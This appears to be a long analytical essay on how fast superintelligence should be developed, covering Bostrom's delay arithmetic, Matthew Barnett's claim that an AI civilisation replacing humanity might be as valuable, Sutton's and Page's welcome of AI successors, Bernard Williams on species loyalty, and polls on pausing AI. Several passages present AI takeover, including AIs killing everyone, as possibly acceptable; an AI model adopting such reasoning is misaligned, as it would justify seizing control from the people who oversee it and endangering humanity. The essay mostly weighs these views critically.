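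Someone who follows Gloor's advice can want superintelligence and still insist on delaying it until the safeguards exist. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using that time for better testing and monitoring of AI, restrictions on its use and international cooperation, all of which people worried about extinction also want. It also proposes considering questions they might neglect, such as how AI will affect animals and whether AI itself could suffer.

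### Is the present that bad, and will it stay that way?

Most people say that their lives are worth living, and even the elderly hospital patients in the study Bostrom cited mostly wanted to keep nearly all the time they had left. These answers are evidence against a negative S for human life. Metzinger would attribute them to existence bias, but if we ignore people when they say that their lives are good, we have no obvious reason to believe them when they say that they are suffering.

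These surveys are weaker evidence against Benatar, because people can be glad to go on living even if it would have been better never to have been born. The surveys also leave out chickens and other animals, which can't answer them, so the case for a negative S is strongest when it depends on animals.

A bad present could also lead to a good future. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues for the claim in its title. The essay starts from the worry that people in the future might have terrible lives or that humane values might have little influence, then estimates what humanity's survival is worth over the long run. This is the right quantity to estimate, since extinction would prevent the future but wouldn't undo past suffering. The commenter who described the chickens is less hopeful, and thinks farming shows how powerful beings treat powerless ones they don't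 care about. Factory farming grew as people became richer, which supports the commenter's view, but people built the farms to make cheap meat and might abandon them if they could make it more cheaply without animals.

They might also do so without superintelligence. Campaigners have already won bans on some kinds of cage, and ordinary research could produce better substitutes for meat. Such progress would raise S. Suppose someone thinks the present year is worse than nothing but expects reforms to raise S to 50. With the values in the first row of the table, she should go ahead only if q is below 2.7%, a third of the limit for someone who expects the misery to continue.

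## Whose civilisation is worth saving: Matthew Barnett's case against delay

Suffering-focused writers count the pain of any mind that can feel, whether a person's, a chicken's or a machine's. Matthew Barnett, who described himself as on the accelerationist side, is just as impartial about lives that go well. He argues that if AIs took over from humanity, they might build a civilisation worth as much as ours. If so, the loss would be much smaller than people who want to slow AI usually assume.

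Catastrophe here means an AI takeover, in which AIs kill everyone or permanently take control from humans and then carry on without them. If the AIs stopped working soon afterwards and left the Earth dead, Barnett's argument wouldn't apply.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Barnett criticises an argument for delay that longtermists often make and that goes back to Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion stars, and that ten billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers ran simulated people instead, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

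Bostrom concluded that avoiding disaster matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour speed overwhelmingly. He reasoned that a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while a disaster that stopped humanity from ever settling space would lose nearly all of it.

Suppose the future would last T years and be equally valuable throughout. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of its value. Cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point gains about a hundredth of its value. The two are equal when

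d/T = 1/100, or d = T/100.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion, d is ten million, and a longer future makes d larger. This is why Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The calculation gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one. With the 1% annual discount rate that Jones used, one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about a year. Longtermists reject such discounting, but they have largely forgotten the loss from delay that gave Bostrom's paper its name. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase for the value lost by failing to expand into space at all.

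In the same paper, Bostrom also considered someone who counts only people who already exist. On this view, the only loss from extinction would be existing people's remaining years, which Bostrom put in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. But some existing people might live long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%, and those people might gain billions of years of life. He concluded that someone with this view should emphasise speed, and weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe. He works out that balance in detail in his 2026 paper.

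### What would survive a takeover

Barnett set out his objection in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It has five steps:

1. An asteroid that killed all complex life would end every chance of a future civilisation, so Bostrom's argument applies to it in full.
2. An AI takeover might leave a civilisation of AIs, which could spread through space as humans would have done.
3. An impartial utilitarian counts well-being equally in every being that has it, and so has no basic preference for humans over AIs.
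4. If the AIs' lives could be as good as ours, a takeover would destroy human rule and the people then alive, but not most of the future's value.
5. The people now alive mostly gain from speed, unless the risk is high, because advanced AI could cure diseases and ageing before they die.

Barnett concludes that people who make the standard case for delay usually rely on a preference for the human species. He calls this preference speciesist, meaning that it discriminates by species much as racism discriminates by race.

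Bostrom's paper lends some support to the second and third steps. It defines an existential risk by what happens to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to humans, and its larger estimate counts people who would exist only inside computers. On that definition, a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the AIs would realise far less of the future's potential than people could.

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the replacement of one generation by the next. Everyone who runs the world today will die, and people who don't yet exist will run it instead. He says that AIs killing everyone would be a disaster for those killed, but argues that the future could still go well afterwards, as it can after any generation dies.

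His claim is also narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. A utilitarian could consistently argue for delay by showing that AIs wouldn't be conscious, or that a takeover would cause immense suffering. Barnett complains that people who want delay rarely make either argument.

### How equal the two futures would have to be

Barnett gives no figure for how good an AI civilisation would be. If its value is a fraction *a* of the value of a future that people control, cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point gains about (1 − *a*)/100 of the future's value, instead of the 1/100 it would gain if an AI civilisation were worth nothing. If the future lasts a billion years, that cut in risk is worth a delay of up to roughly 10 million × (1 − *a*) years.

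| Value of an AI civilisation (a) | Delay worth accepting for a one-point cut in risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 5 million years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years |
| 0.99999 | 100 years |
| 1 | none |
| above 1 | none, because a takeover would be the better outcome |

The impersonal case for delay fails only if an AI civilisation is worth almost exactly as much as a human one, or more. If it is worth even 1% less, a small cut in risk still justifies waiting more than 5,000 years. If it is worth more, an impartial utilitarian should hope for an AI takeover. In another essay, Barnett accepts that utilitarianism might favour creating such AIs even if they caused human extinction.

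A commenter called it a very strong claim that human and AI civilisations have comparable value. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than ours. He thought that, with so little evidence either way, people should suspend judgement instead of assuming that humans would do better.

That is a fair answer to someone who treats a as zero without argument, but suspending judgement doesn't make the two futures equal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs would feel nothing, which would make their civilisation worthless to someone who cares about experience, and a 50% chance that it would be as good as ours. The expected value of a is then 0.5. It would be 1 only if a civilisation of conscious AIs were twice as good as ours, which is possible but also needs an argument.

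Even if the expected value of a were exactly 1, an impartial utilitarian would have a reason to wait. On these assumptions, a year's delay loses one billionth of the future, and research during that year might show whether people or AIs would make more of it. A tiny chance of learning the answer and acting on it would be enough to justify the wait. The delay would be meant to establish who should inherit the future, and the answer might be AIs.

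The roughly 60 million people who die in a year barely affect this sum. Barnett objects to that result, but it follows from giving the far future so much weight, with or without a preference for humans.

### Would the AIs have lives worth living?

Barnett's second essay argues that AIs which took over would probably be conscious. Octopuses seem to be conscious, though the last ancestor they shared with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness therefore probably evolved more than once and may not be rare. He adds that most scientific theories explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a computer could process information that way too.

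The octopus is better evidence about consciousness in animals than in machines. Octopuses and humans both have nervous systems made of living cells, which evolved in creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Nobody knows which of these shared features are necessary for consciousness.

Barnett is willing to give moral weight to preferences as well as feelings, so he can allow that an AI might matter even if it felt nothing. One commenter asked whether a thermostat, or a plant that grows towards the light, has preferences. Barnett answered that companies have strong economic reasons to build AIs that act much more like people than a thermostat does, and that his argument requires only that a large number of AIs matter, not that all of them do. The commenter still thought it was an open question whether acting on goals is enough to make a being matter morally.

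Conscious AIs could also create a future with very little value. Barnett quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks people picture AIs as automated children making strange new art. Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit.

Barnett replies that a mind can enjoy pursuing an odd goal. He considers a person's wish for a luxury watch no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and thinks satisfying either might feel good. He also expects AIs to have less strange goals than making paperclips, because developers train them largely on human writing.

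Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book, they write that they care about all minds, including ones that run on transistors and have alien values. But they argue that most possible minds wouldn't want a universe full of different civilisations, and that a superintelligence that didn't want such a universe could use its head start to stop other civilisations from arising.

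Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone on Earth, then burns the children of alien species for fuel as it spreads, and uses the galaxies to stage puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex, because no two puppets speak the same lines, but nobody is watching and the AI has no feelings.

Barnett can reply that "most possible minds" includes many that nobody would build, so claims about most possible minds are weak evidence about an AI that learned from human books. He concedes, though, that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. A swindler, for example, can understand honesty without being honest. Training on human writing teaches an AI what people value, but the main dispute is over how far it also makes the AI value those things.

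A better argument for Barnett is that people might not create much value in the future either. Few people are total utilitarians, who want there to be as many happy lives as possible. Birth rates are falling, and when people breed conscious creatures in large numbers, it is mostly for food. Barnett expects a human-controlled civilisation to spend most of its resources on its own consumption. Under either human or AI control, he thinks, economic efficiency would determine whether the AIs doing the work were conscious.

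This argument holds even if AIs are unkind, as long as people are about as indifferent. But if even 1% of people cared enough to use their share of the stars to create flourishing lives, they would produce far more value than an AI that created none. And if human indifference does make both futures of little value, that is a reason to improve what people want before they gain so much power.

### Worse by whose lights?

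Several readers rejected Barnett's demand for impartiality. One wrote that AIs probably won't care about the same things as humans, so a universe they controlled would be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked who "our" referred to, since people's values differ. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments, to see whether those arguments favour an arbitrary group.

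He also coined the word "shumanity" for the set of people alive today. They will all die, and their particular values will disappear with them, even if humanity lasts for ever. He saw no obvious reason to think that their replacement by AIs would be much worse than their replacement by other humans.

A commenter argued that the next generation inherits its parents' genes and culture and so shares most of their values, while AIs are likely to share far fewer. The commenter also thought that living people owe something to the next few generations and have no right to give those generations' influence to machines. Barnett answered that AIs will inherit something too, because people's data and training methods will shape them.

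The commenter's reason also weakens the comparison with North America. People elsewhere would still care about friendship, fairness and their children if North American values disappeared, but perhaps nobody would if human values did.

Caring about human values in this way isn't prejudice in favour of the human species, because someone with those values could welcome AIs that shared them and dread human descendants who didn't. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing the future to them.

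Barnett doubts that ordinary people care much about the human species. He imagines offering them two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets 100 more years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the first.

They probably would, but the choice shows only that they wouldn't make such a terrible sacrifice to preserve the species. In a fairer test, everyone would get the same 100 good years, and the only question would be who should come next. Scheffler's infertility example suggests that people would mind a great deal if no human beings came after them.

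### The people who would have to wait

The last step of Barnett's argument is a calculation about people now alive. It assumes a 2% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which a ten-year pause would halve. He estimates that 68 million people a year would die during the pause, or 680 million in total, about 8.3% of the world's population. If AI would have saved all of them, the pause would let 8.3% of people die to reduce the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point. Barnett notes that 680 million deaths is more than in both world wars and the Mongol conquests combined.

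The essay says that speed looks like the better choice for living people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%. It cites Jones, who found that the tolerable risk rises sharply if AI lengthens lives. But the answer also depends on how much waiting would lower the risk. If a ten-year delay would halve the risk, and AI would have saved everyone who dies during those years, living people break even at a starting risk of about 15%. If the delay would cut the risk by 90%, they break even at about 9%.

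One commenter expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. He was also in his mid-twenties and thought his chance of dying from natural causes within 20 years was low, so slowing AI seemed strongly in his interest.

Barnett looked up American mortality tables and found that a typical 25-year-old man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45. That was close to Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in the next 20 years. He then asked whether the commenter had any elderly relatives he cared about. The commenter answered that he also valued humanity not going extinct "a fair amount", even though he thought total utilitarianism was silly.

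This exchange shows that the disagreement depends little on the value of AI civilisations. A young man who expects waiting to make AI much safer can want a pause for purely selfish reasons, regardless of whether the AIs that might kill him would go on to build a valuable civilisation.

### Those who would welcome a successor

Barnett calls a takeover a disaster for the people it killed, but others are less troubled by the prospect. One is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. In an undated remark quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares, he imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone, and asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life".

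In 2025 he told Patel that succession to AIs, or to humans enhanced by AI, was inevitable. He argued that nobody governs the world as a whole, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He described the change as one of four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life.

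Sutton then said that people who think the present is very good will be suspicious of change, and added, "In fact, I think it's pretty bad. So I'm open to change."

This is an unusually direct example of a judgement about the present leading someone to tolerate risk. But a low opinion of the present doesn't show that the proposed change is better. Patel replied that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have seen that the tsar was failing and still wanted to know what kind of change was coming.

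Even if AIs will inevitably run the world, it doesn't follow that they should do so soon. A succession in 200 years would let everyone now alive live out their lives and leave more time to influence what the successors are like. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. A takeover that killed everyone could hardly be voluntary, so his own principle supports waiting until people agree.

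Sutton nevertheless opposes the means governments would probably use to enforce a wait. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He said in Shanghai in September 2025 that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), the summary of a talk he gave that February, calls AI the universe's "inevitable next big step" and recommends meeting it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

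Google co-founder Larry Page once expressed a similar view. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a New York Times report that he called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life.

Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for a podcast series on the "Worthy Successor", offers a more demanding version of the idea. In the series, which includes *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he asks researchers and policy leaders how people should define and create an intelligence fit to follow humanity. If a successor has to be worthy, people need to know what would make it worthy before they build it, which is a reason for patience.

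### The human prejudice

Sutton invited Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2008), the English philosopher Bernard Williams argues that the universe has no point of view, so human beings are neither important nor unimportant to it. They are important to us, which is unsurprising because we are human.

People send help to someone trapped in a burning building without first checking how intelligent or self-aware the person is. Critics of speciesism say that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that racists, when they had to justify themselves, invented other reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of their victims, while people who favour humans mostly don't offer any further reason.

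He admits that this difference doesn't prove they are free of prejudice. But he thinks the critics' position is no stronger. If they say that rationality or self-awareness is what matters, they have to explain why, and their explanation will be that we value those things, but we also value human beings.

*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, raises a good objection. Someone can deny that humans matter more than other beings without claiming to speak for the universe, because that denial is a human judgement too. Barnett makes no such claim. He told his readers that he doesn't think any moral view is objectively more reasonable than another. He simply prefers to count future minds equally. Williams's argument shows that partiality to humans needn't be a mistake, but it doesn't show that Barnett is wrong to reject it.

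Williams also attacks the imaginary observer some utilitarians use as a guide, who impartially takes in all the world's suffering. Anyone who really felt all of it, he says, would want to annihilate the planet. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu both objected that this ignores happiness, which the observer would feel too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers on Williams's behalf that no sane person could bear so much suffering, whatever pleasures came with it. That may be true, but people can weigh harms fairly without feeling them all, as a health minister can when comparing vaccines for diseases she has never had.

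Williams imagines kind and reasonable aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. He expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters, and thinks the resisters' loyalty to their species would be an intelligible ethical idea. He then supposes that the aliens, who are wise and well informed, conclude that things would go better without us. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

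Grau reports that Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Savulescu wrote that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". He also thought that people could resist the aliens out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether impartial morality could justify resisting them.

Williams was writing about aliens, but AIs would raise the same difficulty. He noticed that no animal can ask people to justify how they treat it, so humans have only ever had to defend their preference for humans to other humans. If AIs could understand that preference and object to it, people would owe them a justification too.

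AIs might not all be outsiders, however. Savulescu asks readers to imagine discovering that half the people they know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks few of us would mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would still regard them as human in the everyday sense, which depends on sharing a way of life and not on genes. If Grau is right, loyalty to humanity could one day extend to AIs that lived among us as neighbours, though it wouldn't extend to AIs that killed people.

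Loyalty gives people a reason to resist a takeover, but not to delay AI by ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The ten-million-year figure depends on every additional life adding to the total, whereas a woman who is loyal to her family needn't want it to have as many members as possible. Grau doesn't try to settle how much being human should count, and Cohen put no figure on the value of keeping particular things. Barnett is therefore right that people can't simply combine Bostrom's enormous numbers with a special attachment to their own species.

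### What to save, and how long to wait

Suppose the risk of an AI takeover that kills everyone is 10%, and a ten-year pause would cut it to 5%. Also suppose 8.3% of the people now alive would die during the pause, and AI could have saved all of them. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on what someone means by the civilisation they want to protect.

| What is worth saving | Is the pause worthwhile? | What could change the answer |
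|---|---|---|
| The people now alive | No: 90% of them survive if AI arrives now, and 87% after the pause | A larger fall in risk, or an AI that would save fewer people |
| The human species | Yes | A takeover that left some humans alive |
| Human values | Yes | AIs that reliably shared those values |
| Any flourishing minds | Yes, if an AI civilisation would be even slightly worse than a human one | Good evidence that it would be better |

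Barnett thinks someone who cared only about the species would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, letting billions of people die, to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. But an AI that kept a few thousand people in a reserve would also preserve the species, and hardly anyone would call that a success. Most people who talk about saving humanity probably mean saving its values, its freedom or the people they know.

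Someone who wants to save human values has the most practical reason to wait, because people can use the time to learn how to pass those values on to AIs. That person would then need no further delay, and could accept AIs in charge more easily than someone who insists on human rule.

Barnett combines two of these concerns, favouring people alive now but remaining impartial about everyone who comes later. If he gave the far future its full impersonal weight, even a slight expectation that AIs would do worse than people should lead him to support the pause. To oppose it, he must either think that AIs would do at least as well or limit how much the distant future counts against the lives of people he knows.

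## What people say when they are asked

Barnett suspects that most people care little about the survival of the human species as such. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested something close to this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no disaster, a disaster that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. They then asked those people which difference was greater, between no disaster and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. "Catastrophe" here means extinction, though several of the polls described below leave the term undefined.

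The philosopher Derek Parfit devised an earlier version of the question. He expected most people to say the first difference was greater, but he thought the second was. In the later version, if only deaths count, the first difference is 80% of humanity and the second is the remaining 20%. Someone who chooses the second must therefore think that losing humanity's future is worse than the deaths of another 60% of the people now alive.

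The researchers surveyed 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, giving each person one of five versions of the question at random. The table shows the share who thought the second difference was greater.

| What people read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A plain description | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Nobody dies, but people can no longer have children | 47% | 29% |
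| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a wonderful future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people usually think about the victims and forget the long run. In one version of their question, nobody dies but people become unable to have children, as in Scheffler's infertility case. Most people still thought the step from no infertility to 80% of the world was worse than the step from 80% to everyone, so the end of humanity may trouble them less than Scheffler supposed. But they may also have been thinking of the terrible personal loss to the 80% who could not have children.

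In the last version, people read that humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. This version had the largest effect in both countries. Similarly, in a separate survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). But quality of life may not explain the whole effect, because people who read the last version were also told that humanity would recover if 80% died, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

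People's view of the future therefore affects how bad they think extinction would be, but this needn't make them want slower AI. In the experiment, the wonderful future arrives unless everyone dies, so nobody has to take a risk to reach it, and S would be as high as G in the break-even formula. If people thought that only superintelligence could bring that future, describing it to them would raise G but not S, and they should accept more risk.

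Schubert and colleagues also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. After reading only the plain description, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking thought the second difference was greater. People who campaign about AI risk may therefore start from a judgement that most of their audience doesn't share without prompting.

### Values and priorities

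*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of small samples of Americans and Chinese people. In both countries, about two thirds said extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent at 15%. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%. These thresholds show only how much else people think governments should attend to, not how much risk they would accept in exchange for something. When another American sample ranked eight goals, preventing extinction came below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law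 and order.

An experiment with 1,000 Americans suggests that people don't work out their priorities from such thresholds. The researchers first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it made no detectable difference to how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and other goals. In a different study, a short course in expected value also made no detectable difference to how people would divide resources.

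It is hard to infer people's values from the policies they support, because a person may favour a policy first and answer questions about probability and value separately.

### Do poorer people welcome AI more?

Jones's model implies that poorer people should accept more risk for the sake of growth. International survey results seem to fit this at first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which combines several surveys, including one by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

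Singapore doesn't fit an explanation based on income, because it is one of the world's richest countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) groups it with Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as countries where more than 80% of people say AI will profoundly change their lives within three to five years. That answer is also weak evidence of optimism, since people can expect a profound change and dread it.

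Japan doesn't fully fit the pattern either. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) reports that 47% of Japanese respondents to a survey by the polling company Ipsos were excited about AI products and 31% were anxious. The level of excitement was close to the 30-country average of 52% a year earlier, but the low level of anxiety is more unusual.

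Expected gains may explain excitement about AI better than present income does. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), the most excited countries tended to be those where most people thought AI would help the national economy, such as Thailand and Indonesia. This is compatible with Jones's model, which assumes that everyone shares in the growth. But someone could expect AI to help the economy whether they thought life was good or bad.

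Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asians are also the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, and people who trust the regulator may expect less harm from the same technology. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are richer and better educated than their neighbours, which makes these surveys unsuitable for testing a claim about poverty.

Within the United States, the pattern is reversed. In a survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, a research centre that studies the governance of AI, people earning more than $100,000 were more supportive of developing AI than the poorest group, and graduates were more supportive than people who hadn't been to college. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed. Richer people may be more supportive because they expect to own the companies that benefit, while a truck driver may expect to lose his job.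 One driver told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

### Do older people want it sooner?

Bostrom's model implies that old people should favour an earlier launch, because they are more likely to die before a later one. A survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Among people under 30, 70% said "too fast", compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

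The difference is in the direction Bostrom's model predicts, but it is small, and most of the older group still objected to the pace. Younger people might object more because they think AI is more dangerous, rather than because they have more time to wait. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a poll of 3,543 Australians in which a quarter believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. The share was 32% among people aged 25 to 34 and 21% among those aged 65 and over.

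Other surveys don't show older people wanting AI developed faster. In the same Australian poll, they were more sceptical that AI solves more problems than it creates. In the GovAI survey, Americans aged between 38 and 72 were less supportive of developing AI than younger adults were. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that in the company's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited (56%). A September 2026 poll covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that views on AI weren't closely related to age.

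The surveys count against the idea that old people are already asking for faster AI development. They don't refute Bostrom, because his argument is about what would be best for old people if superintelligence could stop them from ageing. An 80-year-old who doesn't expect that doesn't have this reason to want AI sooner.

### What risk would people accept?

An Australian survey of 933 people came closer than most to measuring a break-even risk. Half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

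Suppose that someone has 40 years left and cares only about her own life expectancy. If the catastrophe would kill her, refusing the gamble makes sense only if

0.99 × (40 + 20w) < 40,

where w is the value of an extra year compared with one she already expects to have. This means that w must be below about 0.02, so that an extra year is worth about a week of her present life. Few people can believe that, even before counting the benefit of solving climate change. The refusers probably care about everyone else who would be harmed, dislike gambling with survival, or doubt that they would really get the 20 years. Their answer doesn't show that they think the present world is 99% as good as it could be.

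Haggstrom had predicted that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. The Australian result partly supports this, though up to half of the sample might accept a 1% risk for a much smaller benefit.

Four in five people in the survey supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. At today's death rate, as many people die in ten years as would be expected to die from a 7.6-percentage-point risk of extinction. A 4.5-point cut in extinction risk would therefore outweigh a ten-year delay if AI could have prevented fewer than about 60% of those deaths. The same cut would outweigh a 50-year delay if AI could have prevented fewer than about 12% of the deaths over that period. People who expect AI to prevent more deaths than that could still support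 a 50-year delay if they also cared about future generations.

It isn't clear how many respondents thought about deaths during the delay, and a person who hears only that a delay makes AI safer has little reason to oppose it. In the discussion under *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, which reports an earlier wave of the survey, one of its authors accepted that answers might change if the questions made the trade-offs more obvious.

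There is less evidence about people's wider outlook. In the GovAI survey, Americans with no religious affiliation supported developing AI more than others did, by about the same margin as people with high incomes. Religious people might value the human condition more, or they might know fewer programmers, who were the most supportive group. None of these results relates people's satisfaction with their lives to the speed of AI development they favour, which would be the most direct test of whether contentment makes people cautious.

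### Slowing, pausing and banning

In recent American polls, few people want AI to go faster, but the share who want it to stop varies. Two of the polls are linked to campaigns. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, about a bill from two progressive politicians. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently.

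Quinnipiac University, which has no such campaign to promote, ran a poll that offered people a choice of four speeds for AI development. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports the poll in Arabic.

| Poll | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
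| Data for Progress, September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | The pace of powerful AI | 30% pause; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% go faster |

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of respondents wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Less than half that share chose a pause in the Quinnipiac poll a year later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This is most likely because Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% chose. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

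The campaign polls are some evidence of public support for slowing AI. Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of either slowing or pausing, and in the Data for Progress poll, even among Republicans, 63% supported the bill. But the polls can't show how many people would still want a permanent ban on superintelligence after comparing it with a long delay. The bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so respondents who liked only one had to accept or reject both.

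People may want slower AI for reasons other than extinction risk. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least persuasive theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most persuasive themes. Someone who wants slower AI to protect her job might accept a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for cancer, or might accept no risk.

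### How wording changes the answers

Much of the international evidence is about AI products, and people can enjoy a chatbot without accepting a risk of extinction. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) adds that many of the people who are excited about AI are also nervous about it, which a single score for how much a country likes AI doesn't show.

People also differ in how much they have heard about AI. New Space Economy summarises a survey of 25 countries in which people who were online almost constantly had consistently heard more about AI than people who used the internet less. In Poland, 68% of the almost constant users had heard a lot, compared with 26% of the less frequent users. People in a poor country with little internet access might seem relaxed about AI because fewer of them have heard of its dangers.

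Answers to questions about extinction are especially sensitive to wording. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority when they considered the statement by itself, but a similar sample placed it sixth out of eight in the ranking described above.

Estimates of the risk vary even more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for people at a Harvard event, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the difference. But the organisers had also added "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of letting people write any number.

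In 2023 the polling company YouGov changed one of its polls to avoid such effects. It let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and asked about eight other possible causes of human extinction. It was also concerned that asking about pausing AI before asking about extinction might have made people more negative about the technology.

### What a better study would ask

A decisive study would measure people's values and beliefs separately, then ask the same people how fast AI should be developed. Participants would rate their own lives and the present world against death and the best future they could imagine. They would also say how dangerous they think AI is, how much each year of safety work would help, and whether people like them would receive AI's benefits.

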